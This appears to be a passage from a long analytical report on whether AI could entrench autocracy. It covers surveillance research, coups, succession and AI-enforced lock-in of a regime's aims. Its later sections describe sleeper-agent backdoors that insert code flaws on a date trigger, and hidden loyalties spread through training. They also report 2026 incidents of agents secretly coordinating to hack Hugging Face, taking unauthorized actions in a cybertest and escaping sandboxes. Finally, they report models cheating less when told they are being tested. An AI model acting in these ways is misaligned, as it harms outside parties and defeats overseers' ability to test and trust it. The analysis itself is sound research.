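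Anthropic cites Xinjiang as repression on a scale that humans alone could not have achieved, which is probably right, but the campaign also took an enormous number of people. In one year the region advertised about 100,000 security jobs, and the government sent more than a million officials to stay in the homes of Muslim families. Because most of China's population is Han, the state had plenty of people from outside the persecuted group to staff the checkpoints. A regime that treated its whole population this way would not have enough outsiders unless machines replaced them.

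Xinjiang is strong evidence that a rich state with good data can crush organized resistance among a minority, but much weaker evidence that a state can do the same to its whole population.

### Facial recognition and protests

The most careful study of whether AI reduces unrest covers all of China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combines 9,267 reports of protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 with about three million government purchasing contracts. From these contracts, it picks out 28,023 that police and other security agencies had signed with facial-recognition companies.

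Local police bought more of this AI in the three months after an outbreak of unrest. The places with the most AI are therefore often those with the most unrest, which makes the AI's effect hard to measure. To get around this, Beraja and colleagues had a computer search 18 kinds of weather data, such as thunder, rain and visibility, for conditions that made unrest more likely. They then compared what happened in such weather in places with more and less police AI.

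Weather of this kind had about a quarter less effect on unrest in prefectures (areas that usually include a city and its surrounding counties) whose stock of police AI was one standard deviation higher. The reduction was about half where police had bought both AI and high-resolution cameras. Cameras without AI made no detectable difference, and neither did AI bought by hospitals, schools and banks, so the results do not just reflect well-run local governments. The estimate for AI alone is somewhat uncertain, because two of its four versions reach only the weakest conventional level of statistical significance.

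Police departments that bought AI hired fewer officers a year later, and more of the new ones worked at desks. Companies that won a security contract after a period of unrest produced about 49 percent more software within two years, including products for ordinary businesses, and became three times as likely to start exporting. Spending on repression therefore helped fund innovation, which is further evidence against the old belief that autocracies have to choose between the two. At least 11 African governments have bought AI surveillance systems, with much of the equipment coming from Chinese suppliers, according to African Arguments' *AI and the New Machinery of African Repression*.

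Beraja and colleagues say that China's political stability does not yet come mainly from AI. China had very few national protest movements to suppress in the years they studied, and the study measures how often local unrest broke out, not how close the country was to revolution.

### More arrests and less welfare

Xu studied an earlier and broader system, the Golden Shield Project, which links police databases to identity checks in hotels, internet cafés and stations. If a person on the police blacklist books a train to Beijing to complain to the central government, the system alerts the local police, who can stop the journey. The government introduced the project in stages, so Xu could compare about 2,860 counties before and after they got it.

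Counties with a complete system increased their spending on police, prosecutors and courts by 4 to 12 percent more than other counties. A later stage added networks of street cameras in 660 pilot counties and city districts. Using a database of 4,531 political detentions between 2006 and 2017, Xu found that arrests of activists nearly doubled in the pilot counties compared with the rest. This small increase, about one extra prisoner per county every ten years, fits the theory that surveillance lets police choose their targets.

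Welfare spending grew more slowly in the counties with better surveillance. Xu argues that a government that cannot tell its dangerous opponents from the merely dissatisfied has to keep everyone fairly content. Once it can tell them apart, it can arrest the dangerous ones and spend less on the rest. The shortfall in welfare, education and farm spending was about 60 percent larger than the increase in security spending, so the counties were not simply moving money from one budget to the other. If Xu is right, a regime's having better information about its people makes them worse off even while it still needs their work.

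By 2017 the pilot counties were arresting no more activists than other counties. The police may have already caught most of the activists, or the rest may have learned to hide. Xu could not tell which, and the two explanations have opposite implications for how long surveillance keeps working.

Newer research looks at how ordinary people react to surveillance. Xu (2022) found that digital surveillance and human informers both discourage political activity, but that the digital kind is less intrusive and can therefore expand without much resistance. Chen and Zhan (2025), in *When Does Surveillance Trigger Resistance?*, ran two experiments with more than 2,000 Chinese internet users and found that acceptance was less automatic. People weighed the benefits of each kind of surveillance against its risks, and telling them that the state wanted to control them made the risks more prominent. In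 *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?*, Chen and Zhan argue that surveillance makes people follow everyday rules more closely, but that the effect weakens as they get used to being watched and learn which violations go unpunished.

The studies are good evidence that surveillance leads to fewer protests and more accurate arrests, but they cannot show that a regime with these tools will never fall. If Kuran is right, a quiet country may contain many people who would protest if others did so first, and frightening people into silence adds to their number. To find them, AI would have to detect opinions they never express, and nobody has tested whether it can do this in a real population close to revolt.

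### Protest despite surveillance

In November 2022 an apartment fire killed ten people in Urumqi, the capital of Xinjiang. Many Chinese people believed that Covid barriers had stopped the victims from escaping. Within days people protested in Urumqi, Shanghai, Beijing and many other cities, and some called for Xi Jinping to resign. Many protesters held up blank sheets of paper, which gave the censors no words to search for.

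Surveillance failed to prevent these protests because they needed hardly any organizing. Almost everyone had lived under the same restrictions and heard about the same fire, so people could guess that others were angry without asking them. Afterward the police used phone data to trace protesters, and the streets were soon quiet. But on December 7 the government dropped most of its Covid restrictions. It had other reasons, including a weak economy and a variant it could no longer contain, though the protests probably affected the timing.

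In 2022 a young Iranian woman, Mahsa Amini, died after the morality police arrested her over her headscarf, and security forces killed about 500 people in the months of protest that followed. The next year the police announced that they would use cameras to identify women with uncovered hair, but many women in Tehran continued to leave their hair uncovered. The state could identify them, but punishing so many people risked setting off another revolt.

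The Stasi had informers throughout the East German opposition and knew that the Leipzig march of October 9, 1989, was coming. Thousands of armed police and soldiers were waiting in the city, but their commanders decided not to use force against so large a crowd. More information could not have saved the regime if its forces were unwilling to shoot.

An autocracy's opponents can use AI too. 80,000 Hours notes that new technology might make it easier to share information and support resistance movements. A dissident could run a downloaded model on a private computer, for example to disguise their writing style. PRIO's *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence* argues that AI's political effects depend heavily on a country's institutions and civil society, and that autocracies do not automatically benefit.

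Still, the government has the advantage. It owns the networks, can restrict access to chips, and can create thousands of AI agents that pose as dissidents. As Amodei points out, people living under such a government would not have powerful AI of their own. AI also helps opponents stay hidden more than it helps them start a movement, because a movement has to reach strangers to grow, and each new contact is a chance for the police to find its members.

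### Why rulers have needed people

Rulers first granted many political rights because they needed people's cooperation. According to Roman tradition, the common people of Rome walked out of the city in 494 BC, during a period of war, and returned only after winning the right to elect officials to protect them. English kings called parliaments largely because they needed money. In October 1905 a general strike shut down Russia's railways and forced Tsar Nicholas II to promise an elected parliament.

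Popular leverage requires both that the ruler needs people and that people can act together. Slave owners needed slaves and Stalin needed workers, but neither the slaves nor the workers could safely refuse to work. Surveillance can therefore weaken popular leverage even without automation. Gains won through this leverage can also be lost. After the 1905 revolution, once the Tsar had regained control of Russia, he dissolved the new parliament twice and changed the election law in favor of landowners.

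Oil-dependent countries offer the closest thing to a test of what happens when rulers need people less. In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries and found that those dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic, a pattern political scientists call one form of the "resource curse". A government funded by oil can keep taxes low, buy off critics and pay for a large police force, and it has little reason to consult anyone.

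Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged the finding in 2011. They followed individual countries over long periods, some since the nineteenth century, and found that countries did not generally become less democratic when their resource income rose. Ross and Jørgen Juel Andersen replied that the resource curse appeared only from about 1980, after governments had taken control of oil profits from foreign companies. Norway was a firm democracy before it found oil in 1969 and has remained one. So oil may help existing autocrats stay in power without turning democracies into autocracies. The argument about racing depends on the effect on existing autocrats.

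In their 2025 essay series *The Intelligence Curse*, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue that AI could weaken people's bargaining power in every country, as oil did in some. Companies would replace workers with cheaper AI, starting with the most junior employees. Governments would then get their revenue from AI companies instead of wages. Schools and hospitals would no longer pay for themselves by making the workforce more productive, and people would have nothing left to bargain with.

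*Gradual Disempowerment*, also from 2025, by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, reaches a similar conclusion without assuming a dictator. It argues that governments, economies and cultures have served people partly because they could not function without them. If AI took over more of the work, competition would push governments and companies to rely less on people, and institutions might stop serving human interests even where elections continued. The risk applies to democracies too, especially one that automated quickly to win a race.

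Oil states are an imperfect guide because their rulers still fear revolt and often pay heavily to prevent it. During the Arab uprisings of 2011, the Saudi king promised his subjects benefits worth about $130 billion. These rulers also depend on oil workers. In late 1978, Iranian oil workers went on strike and cut production from nearly six million barrels a day to less than two million, which did more damage to the Shah than most of the demonstrations. A ruler with fully automated industry and police would not have to worry about revolts or strikes.

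### What doing without people would require

A regime could stop depending on its people's labor only if it automated farms, mines, power plants, transport, repairs and construction as well as offices. Office work may come first. In 2025 Amodei predicted that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, and in January 2026 he thought that the AI systems he calls a "country of geniuses" might be only a year or two away, though possibly much further. But these systems would have no bodies, so they could do physical work only through existing machines.

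China has more industrial robots than any other country, about two million in 2024, and roughly 730 million workers. Most of the robots are arms bolted to a factory floor. If China could build robots able to do any job, and its stock doubled every year from two million, it would have one for each worker after about eight and a half years. If each robot worked around the clock and replaced three people, China would have enough after about seven years. This schedule is optimistic, because Forethought considers annual doubling possible for physical capital soon after artificial general intelligence arrives, which has not happened yet.

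A regime could be fairly safe from strikes without automating everything, once machines could keep the food, electricity, weapons and data centers going. Until then, automation could make the remaining workers more powerful. The Iranian oil workers were a tiny share of the population, but the state could not replace them. But a small group is easier to watch, and cheaper to pay well, than a whole working class.

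Force may be easier to automate than the economy because it takes fewer machines. Ukraine made roughly two million drones in 2024 while fighting for its survival, so a great power could build enough to threaten every large crowd. However, Amodei notes that the drones in that war are not yet fully autonomous. Flying drones also can't do most police work, such as searching a home, making an arrest or guarding a prison.

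Everyday surveillance still depends on people. Deng, Demes and Chen's *Xi Jinping's Surveillance State* describes a system that combines digital technology with grassroots organizations. An algorithm can flag a household, but a local worker has to visit it. China has millions of these workers, and they have friends and relatives among the people they watch.

Rulers have hired foreigners before to avoid depending on their own people. Bahrain recruits many of its police from countries such as Pakistan, and in 2011 it brought in Saudi troops as its own forces crushed a popular uprising. Foreign police have fewer ties to the protesters, but they want to be paid and may leave if the regime looks doomed. A robot army would not need wages or desert, though the few people who controlled it might still turn it against the ruler.

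No country is close to meeting all of these conditions. A great power that put most of its effort into robots might automate much of its police force within a decade, and essential industries somewhat later, if AI and robotics keep advancing quickly. The regime would also have to survive the transition, when millions of people would be losing their jobs while it still needed many others to keep working.

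### Rulers who still want approval

Even a ruler who did not need people might want their approval. The Chinese government has long collected complaints and adjusted some policies in response. Noema's *China's 'responsive' authoritarianism* describes a tension between the government's desire for public engagement and its drive for tighter control, and suggests that the balance may be hard to keep if control becomes the priority. It also found that users creatively mock official propaganda, a sign that the government cares about persuasion but does not always succeed at it.

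How much protection this offers depends on why rulers want approval. If they want it because unpopular governments are in danger, they will stop caring once AI has removed the danger. Xu's finding on welfare spending is some evidence of this. But some rulers believe in a mission or want to be admired by their people and by later generations, and AI would not remove those motives. Still, such rulers could take back whatever they gave their people, and so could their successors.

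### How much longer a regime might last

Even if AI ended popular revolt completely, most of the danger to autocrats would remain. In Svolik's count of leaders who lost power irregularly, uprisings and public pressure for democracy accounted for about a fifth of cases. If a regime has a 2 percent chance of falling each year and a fifth of that risk comes from the public, removing that fifth would cut the annual risk to 1.6 percent and raise the regime's chance of lasting a century from 13 to 20 percent.

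That probably understates the benefit, because many coups begin with street unrest. If half of all coups depend on such unrest, the risk would fall to about 0.9 percent a year, and the chance of lasting a century would rise to about 40 percent. The chance of lasting a thousand years would still be only about one in 10,000.

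## Elite loyalty and succession under AI

A ruler who no longer fears the public still has to fear the generals, ministers and intelligence chiefs who run the country. Governing requires giving these insiders weapons and information, which they can use to take power. The ruler will also eventually die, and the successor may want something different. Svolik distinguishes sharing power with insiders from controlling the masses, and his data on coups suggest that insiders are the greater danger. AI might protect a ruler from insiders and even carry on the ruler's work after death, but somebody would still have to control the AI.

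### Arming people who could depose the ruler

An army strong enough to crush a rebellion is also strong enough to remove the government. Political scientists call this the guardianship dilemma. Many rulers respond by building a second force to watch the first. Omar al-Bashir of Sudan built up a militia, the Rapid Support Forces, partly as protection against his own army. In April 2019 the militia's commander joined the army in overthrowing him, and four years later the two forces went to war with each other.

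Intelligence chiefs are dangerous for a similar reason, since their job is to know who is plotting. In October 1979 the head of South Korea's intelligence agency shot President Park Chung-hee dead at dinner. Chun Doo-hwan, the general who led the murder investigation, seized control of the army within seven weeks and became president the next year.

Fear of subordinates also makes rulers choose them badly. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* presents a model in which repression protects a dictator's power for now but makes the consequences worse if he later loses it. The dictator therefore cares more about loyalty than competence, and makes more disastrous decisions as a result. A ruler with an AI that was both competent and loyal would not have to choose between the two.

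*The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev, 2015) argues that an army strong enough to protect a government is less of a threat to it than it seems. Officers who overthrow a government inherit its enemies, so they have to be able to defeat both. A serious foreign threat therefore makes an army more loyal. If that is right, an autocracy that defeated all its foreign rivals would lose one reason for its generals to obey. This counts against Caplan's expectation that a regime without rivals would be much more stable.

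### Choosing an heir

An heir gains from the ruler's early death, and ambitious officials can rally around the heir while the ruler is still alive. Without an heir, officials expect a succession struggle and prepare for it, and those who expect to lose have a reason to act first.

Mao's attempts to name an heir went badly. The Communist Party's 1969 constitution made Marshal Lin Biao his successor. Two years later, Lin died in a plane crash while fleeing China after what the government called a failed plot to assassinate Mao. Mao's last choice, Hua Guofeng, took over in 1976 and within a month had arrested Mao's widow and three of her allies with help from the commander of the leadership's bodyguards. But by the end of 1978, Deng Xiaoping, whom Mao had purged twice, had become the most powerful man in China.

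The economist Gordon Tullock thought that making a son the heir could solve the problem of succession. A son can usually afford to wait, and other powerful people may accept him because they fear a fight over who rules next. *Hereditary Succession in Modern Autocracies* (2011) tested this idea on 258 autocrats who had ruled since the Second World War without being monarchs. The evidence was consistent with it only where no party had chosen a ruler before. Where the ruler had risen through a party, the next one usually came from the party too. Family succession also leaves few candidates to choose from. A reader quoted in Econlib's book club discussion *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism* adds that the child of an exceptionally brutal founder will probably be less brutal.

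Fixed succession rules also help autocracies stay stable. Andrej Kokkonen and Anders Sundell compared 961 monarchs in 42 European states between 1000 and 1800, and found that they were much less likely to lose their thrones where the eldest son inherited. Everyone knew who came next, and the heir was usually too young to be a threat for many years. Mexico's ruling party, which held the presidency for 71 years, used a rule that wasn't hereditary. Each president served a single six-year term and picked the next candidate near the end of it, so the chosen successor had little time to become a rival.

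But a rule needs someone to enforce it against the ruler. In 2012 Svolik could cite China as a country where leadership changed regularly and by established procedures. In 2018 China abolished the two-term limit on its presidency, and Xi Jinping has now led the party for 14 years.

### How much longer an ageless dictator would rule

Caplan thinks succession matters more than almost anything else, and stresses how much milder Soviet and Chinese rule became after Stalin and Mao. Writing on the economics site Econlib in 2005, he concluded that in technology "the great danger is anything that helps solve the problem of succession". In the later book club discussion, he suggests that successors are often milder because revolutions bring the most fanatical and bloodthirsty people to power, so a country's prospects are bleak until the founders die. If so, the first change of generation matters most.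 China's revolutionary founders are long dead, so Caplan's argument gives no particular reason to expect its next leader to be gentler than the current one.

Caplan puts the chance that an ageless Stalin would still be ruling Russia at 80 percent, according to Wiblin and Harris (2018), in *Oxford's Anders Sandberg on solar flares, the annual risk of nuclear war*. Their guest, Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, disagreed. He had fitted a statistical model to data on political leaders and used it to estimate how long authoritarian leaders would rule if they never aged. On average, they stayed in power only four years longer, on top of about 12. Dictators are most at risk of losing power when they are new, because they have many enemies. The risk falls as they get rid of competitors, then slowly rises again, partly because of age. Most lose power to the people around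 them long before they are too old to rule.

Sandberg's average covers many rulers who were never secure, whereas Stalin had killed nearly everyone who could threaten him. The difference matters because AI might make a ruler as safe from insiders as Stalin was. A 12-year average reign implies a risk of losing power of about 8.3 percent a year, if the risk is constant. A 16-year average implies about 6.3 percent, so ageing accounts for the other 2 points or so. Suppose that AI removed nine-tenths of the risk that has nothing to do with ageing:

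| | Average reign if the ruler ages | Average reign if the ruler does not |
|---|---|---|
| Today's dangers | 12 years | 16 years |
| Nine-tenths of the other dangers removed | 37 years | 160 years |

Ending ageing adds four years in the first row and more than a century in the second. The numbers are crude, because the risk of dying of old age is not constant, but they show why Sandberg's reassuring result might not apply to a dictator with powerful AI. No medicine can stop ageing yet, though AI could speed up the research.

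Nyrup, a political scientist at the University of Oslo, finds that the average age of dictators has risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, while that of democratic leaders has stayed at about 55. Better medicine may explain the change, or dictators may have become better at holding on to power.

### What AI could do about insiders

The simplest remedy is to watch officials more closely. AI could read their messages, track their finances and detect when two generals start meeting in private. China has tried a limited version called Zero Trust. In 2019 the *South China Morning Post* reported that the system, on trial in 30 counties and cities, had caught 8,721 officials in misconduct such as embezzlement. Some local governments had already switched it off, partly because it made officials uncomfortable. A national leader could overrule them, but would still need people to run the system and investigate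 whoever it flagged, and those people could shield their friends or frame their enemies.

If AI reported every conversation, generals and party bosses could no longer threaten a coup. That would also change how power is shared and make the regime more of a personal dictatorship, a type that has usually ended when its ruler fell.

A more drastic remedy is to replace the officials with AI systems. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* points out that many coups succeed because soldiers or security forces take part or stand aside. AI systems that shared the regime's aims would do neither. The ruler would have far fewer potential traitors, but each would need far less help, and a plot is easier to keep secret when fewer people know about it. If a coup takes 20 officers and each has a 10 percent chance of informing on the others, the chance that nobody does is only 12 percent. If automation lets two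 people do it, the chance rises to 81 percent.

Machines would also obey a usurper. In August 1991 Soviet hardliners, including the defense minister and the head of the KGB, detained Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow. The coup collapsed within three days, largely because commanders hesitated and an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament. Robots under the defense minister's command would probably have carried out the attack.

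Weapons could instead reject any command without the right authorization. Many American nuclear weapons already have locks that open only with a code, which stops a thief or a rogue guard from using them. But a lock can't check whether the person giving the order has the right to give it. On July 20, 1944, German officers who thought they had killed Hitler issued the army's emergency orders for putting down unrest, and troops in Berlin began to carry them out. The plot failed partly because Hitler had survived and spoke by telephone to the major whose men had surrounded the government quarter. An automated army would also need to determine whether its commander was alive, free and giving a genuine order, and a telephone call would be much weaker proof now that AI can imitate anyone's voice.

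The most radical proposal is for an AI to continue a dictator's rule after the dictator dies. 80,000 Hours describes how a dictator could put an AI in charge of the armed forces, surveillance and cyberweapons, and tell it to keep pursuing the same goals. Forethought suggests the AI could learn what a regime's founder would have wanted by questioning the founder about difficult cases for years and keeping a huge record of the founder's life and opinions. If scientists learned to copy a human brain into a computer, the regime could ask the copy about new problems instead of guessing from a book the founder had written.

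### Coups by whoever controls the AI

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) explains why these remedies are dangerous for the ruler too. Anyone seizing power has always needed soldiers, officials and workers to cooperate, and their refusal has stopped many attempts. AI that replaces those people removes that obstacle for whoever controls it. The paper is mostly concerned with heads of state and AI company executives taking over democracies, but a dictator's subordinates could use the same methods.

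The team that builds a regime's AI will be the first to use each new model, perhaps months before anyone else. If a new model is much better than earlier ones at hacking and planning, the head of the program could use it to attack the regime's own command network before the ruler's bodyguards had anything comparable.

An engineer could also give a model a hidden loyalty, training it to behave perfectly in every test while secretly serving somebody else, and to act only when a particular signal arrives. A simple version already works. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behavior. A model with a hidden loyalty could also pass it on by tampering with the models it helped to train. The plot might then continue even after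 the engineer who started it had retired or been executed.

Conspirators would not need to corrupt the whole army. In 1966 about 500 soldiers from a Ghanaian army of some 10,000 overthrew President Kwame Nkrumah while he was abroad. Coups often succeed when a small force takes the capital and the rest of the army decides not to fight. Automated units elsewhere might be less likely than human soldiers to stand down, if they were instructed to keep fighting for the old government. But if they all ran the same model, one hidden loyalty in that model could corrupt all of them at once.

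A dictator could hire people to look for hidden loyalties in AI systems, but would probably not understand their work well enough to check it. If only a few people do the auditing, a plotter can bribe or threaten them all. A larger group is harder to corrupt, but more people will then learn how to subvert the systems. Having rival teams audit each other, or buying models from separate developers, would help in the same way a second army does. It would also carry some of the same risk, since two AI forces that distrusted each other could end up fighting.

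The AI itself might also betray the ruler. In a discussion of *AI-Enabled Coups* on the forum LessWrong, one reader argues that someone who used AI to seize power would make it very easy for a misaligned AI to take over, because the usurper would have to trust the AI with the takeover and could not easily use people to control it at the same time. A dictator who replaced the officer corps with machines would face a similar problem, since few people would be left who could stop disobedient machines.

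### The day the leader dies

In a party state where AI runs the police, the guard units in the capital and most of the army, what happens after the leader dies suddenly depends on who can give the AI orders.

Suppose an autocrat dies and nobody else can command the regime's AI systems. The systems will either stop or go on following their last orders. A sensible leader would have given someone backup access, but that person would have been a dangerous rival for years. Keeping the backup hidden until the leader's death would avoid that problem, but the doctor, the chief of staff and the technicians who run the system would be the first to know of the death. Any of them could conceal it and issue orders in the leader's name. A stroke that left the leader alive but unable to speak would be worse, because there might be no agreed moment at which anyone else could take command.

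After a leader's death, the first successor to control an obedient machine army would hardly need to bargain. When Mao died in 1976, Hua Guofeng needed the support of a respected marshal and the commander of the bodyguards before he could arrest his rivals. A successor with a machine army could quickly arrest rivals and potential backers alike, and might rule more absolutely than the dead leader had.

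A committee would avoid many of these dangers. Cryptographers have known since 1979 how to split a key so that, for example, any four of seven people can use it together but three cannot. Suppose that plotters have a 5 percent chance of stealing or buying each share, and that each official has a 10 percent chance of being unreachable in an emergency:

| Shares needed, out of seven | Plotters get enough shares | Too few officials are reachable |
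|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | practically zero |
| 4 | 0.02% | 0.3% |
| 7 | practically zero | 52% |

Requiring four of the seven shares looks by far the safest. If the leader holds one share and dies, the chance of reaching fewer than four of the other six holders is only about 1.6 percent. If the system required all seven, the regime would lose control of its own army when the leader died.

This calculation accounts for theft and bad luck but not for politics. Any four members who agree can use the machines to arrest the other three, then change the rules so that fewer shares are needed. The winners can repeat this until one person is left. When Lenin died in 1924, the Soviet Politburo had six other full members. By the end of 1940, Stalin was the only one of them still alive. Stalin needed years to win over or frighten the people who carried out his purges, but members of an AI-equipped committee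 could act as soon as they had a majority. Each member would know this and might try to form a majority first.

The leader might instead have left an AI in command with fixed instructions, such as choosing the next leader from the Politburo and preventing free elections. Such an AI could enforce a deal between powerful people, which no court in an autocracy can do. Forethought notes that groups who disagree could jointly design an AI to represent a compromise between them, then give it the weapons to enforce that compromise. Members of the Politburo who feared one another might accept the AI's choice because none of them could win by fighting it, which is the same reason that others have accepted a dictator's son.

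For an AI to choose an autocrat's successor, the regime's elites would have to believe that it was neutral, and each would suspect the others of tampering with it. Candidates would also study its criteria and pretend to meet them. If a group of officials could update its instructions, that group would hold the real power, and the struggle would be over who belonged to it. If nobody could update them, the regime would be stuck with the founder's mistakes, including any in the instructions.

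The founder might not want such an AI anyway. It would need to judge when the leader had died or become incapable before taking command, so plotters could try to convince it that a healthy leader was dead or mad. If the leader could not overrule it, the AI would be a more dangerous heir than Lin Biao. Dictators who trust nobody may put off switching it on until it is too late.

### A new ruler or a free country

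Nearly all of these dangers threaten the ruler more than the autocracy. If the head of an AI program seized a machine army, the country would have a new dictator with the same machines. After Park's murder in 1979, South Korea came under Chun's dictatorship, which lasted until mass protests won free elections in 1987. Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Erica Frantz studied 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2014 and found that the regime survived the death 92 percent of the time. The Soviet Communist Party stayed in power for another 38 years after Stalin died.

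Each succession is still a chance for the regime to end, and automation might improve that chance in one respect. In 1985 the Politburo chose Gorbachev, who proved a far bolder reformer than most of its members expected, and six years later hardliners with tanks tried to stop him. A reformer who inherited a completely obedient machine army would have no such hardliners to fear and could free the country by decree. But a crueler successor would face no resistance either, so the country's future would depend more on the ruler's character as the machines became more obedient.

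If rulers lived longer, a country would have fewer successions in which its regime might fall. If rulers died every 20 years and 92 percent of regimes survived each death, fewer than 2 percent would survive the 50 deaths in a thousand years. If rulers lasted 160 years, there would be only about six deaths, and about 61 percent of regimes would survive. An AI that never handed over power would have no successions, and its rule could last as long as it kept to its instructions.

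## Whether AI could hold a regime's aims fixed

A party can stay in power for generations and end up pursuing something its founders would have hated. The Chinese Communist Party had taken over nearly all private industry by 1956, but in 2001 its leader proposed letting private business owners join the party. An autocracy that meant to rule for thousands of years would have to prevent such changes, because some later generation of rulers might decide to hold free elections. Forethought argues in *AGI and Lock-in* that AI could prevent these changes by storing the founders' aims and carrying them out.

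### Storing aims and checking decisions

To hold a regime's aims fixed, its founders would first record what they wanted in much more detail than any constitution or holy book contains. An AI that had learned their views could then answer new questions on their behalf, including moral questions raised by new technology, which nobody can put to the people who wrote the Bible. The regime could keep many copies of this AI.

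Computers can repair damaged copies by comparing them. Suppose that random damage changes one binary digit in a thousand in each of three copies between checks. A given digit will be wrong in two copies only about three times in a million, so the majority is almost always right. More efficient codes achieve the same reliability with less storage.

A similar method protects calculations. Several machines perform each step, and the next step uses the most common answer. The hardware needed per step grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a trillion-step calculation needs about twice as much hardware per step as a million-step one.

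Keeping the record intact is easier than acting on it, because an AI that runs a police force has to learn about the world, and what it learns might change its aims. Forethought's main remedy is for the regime to judge difficult cases with fresh copies of the AI that stored the founders' aims. These copies would have had no chance to drift, and they would learn only what they needed to judge the case. Each would receive the evidence in a different order, so that the order did not decide the result. The AI systems doing everyday work would consult these copies when unsure, and engineers would often reset the everyday systems to a state that had passed its tests. A majority vote among several systems would then catch random mistakes.

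### Why more votes may not help

Suppose each of five AI systems makes the wrong decision 1 percent of the time, independently of the others. Their majority vote is wrong only if at least three make the same mistake. There are ten ways to choose three of the five, so the chance is about 10 × 0.01³ × 0.99², or roughly one in 100,000.

The calculation fails if the systems have the same weaknesses. Copies of one model learned from the same data in the same way, so a situation that misleads one will probably mislead the rest. Suppose that a tenth of each system's errors come from flaws they all share, and that the other errors are independent:

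| Systems voting | Majority wrong if all errors are independent | Majority wrong if a tenth are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 3 | 1 in 3,400 | 1 in 800 |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 9 | 1 in 82 million | 1 in 1,000 |

A regime that put one vital decision a day to a vote of five would get one wrong about every 270 years if the voters erred independently, but about every three years if they shared some errors. Adding voters would not reduce the shared errors.

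Forethought recognizes part of this problem. It treats only small hardware faults as independent errors, and recommends majority voting among copies only against drift that is effectively random. It also suggests giving each copy slightly different experiences, which would remove some shared errors but not those from the original training. A regime could train several models separately, but they would probably learn from much of the same text and so could still share errors.

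### Whether AI would be loyal and stay loyal

Perfect records don't help a regime whose AI does not share its aims. Forethought is less certain that AI can be aligned than that information can be preserved, but it gives several reasons for optimism. Designers might build AI without the desires for survival and status that compete with loyalty in people. They could also test it in many simulated crises and examine its internal calculations for signs of disloyalty.

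A regime that already dominated the world would also face an easier version of the problem. AI about as capable as a person would be enough, and the regime could spend years checking the AI because no rival could overtake the regime in the meantime. The regime might even accept AI whose aims were only close to its own, if the alternative was to trust many future generations of people.

A regime still in the race would have none of these advantages. Katzke and Futerman argue that competition pushes states to build superintelligence before they can control it properly. So a victorious autocracy might have time to make its AI safe only after it already depended on AI built in a hurry.

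An AI that began loyal might not stay loyal. Error correction ensures that a program runs correctly, but its aims can still change as it learns. Human values seem to be mixed up with habits, intuitions and ways of thinking, and the same may be true of AI. Most aims also depend on other concepts. If an AI was ordered to protect the nation and its idea of a nation gradually changed, it might end up protecting something the regime's founders would not recognize.

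### What happens if alignment fails

A regime that noticed early that its AI was misaligned might switch it off and go back to human police and soldiers. Forethought thinks a failure to solve alignment would more likely end with misaligned AI ruling the world. That could be just as permanent, since the AI could protect its own aims with the same copies and checks. But the dictator would have lost power along with everyone else, and perhaps no one would be left alive.

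Suppose an autocracy has won and handed its government over to AI, with a 60 percent chance that the AI stays loyal, a 30 percent chance that it takes over, and a 10 percent chance that the regime returns to human officials. The chance that AI makes the autocracy permanent is then at most 60 percent, but the chance of some permanent loss could be as high as 90 percent, because an AI takeover could also be permanent. A democracy could lose control of its AI in the same way.

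### How well developers controlled AI in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI gave tens of thousands of AI agents a test of hacking skill in which some tasks were accidentally impossible. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, discovered a way to exchange messages and used it to look for ways to cheat. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, though they recognized that this was outside their task. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. OpenAI did not know that its agents were hacking Hugging Face, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

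The agents were trying to pass a test, not to seize power. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a short summary by one of the investigators, adds that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. But the incident is a good example of correlated errors. A single unreleased model was behind most of the attack, while another, GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for only about 5 percent of the activity. By July 11, the great majority of the agents then using the message board were taking part, so a vote among them would probably have approved the attack. A regime could try to stop its AI judges from communicating, but OpenAI had also tried to keep these agents apart.

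Anthropic's models also went beyond their instructions. The UK AI Security Institute ran a hacking test of Claude Mythos 5 with internet access and the usual safeguards off. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unauthorized actions that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The company traced this and other incidents partly to poor security. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it also blamed motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. An AI police force with that willingness to do harm might meet a target for preventing protests in ways its rulers never intended.

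After the summer's incidents, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". In November it kept the "low" rating for its newest model, Mythos 5.2. Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agreed with that rating in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the company's safety report. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* that the new model was less likely to break out of closed test environments.

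Good test results are less reassuring if the model knows it is being tested. In 43 percent of transcripts from one Anthropic audit, the model's internal activity suggested that awareness of being tested had affected one of its choices. For three earlier models, the figure was between 32 and 36 percent. cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company barely estimates how much this awareness changes the model's behavior.

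A small experiment suggests that telling a model it is being tested can change its behavior a great deal. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave the public version of the same model a task that tempted it to cheat. It cheated 34 percent of the time, but only 7 percent when the instructions said the task was part of a behavioral test. That notice made little difference to the previous version, which cheated 57 percent of the time without it and 53 percent with it. The experiment took a few days and covered only one task, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

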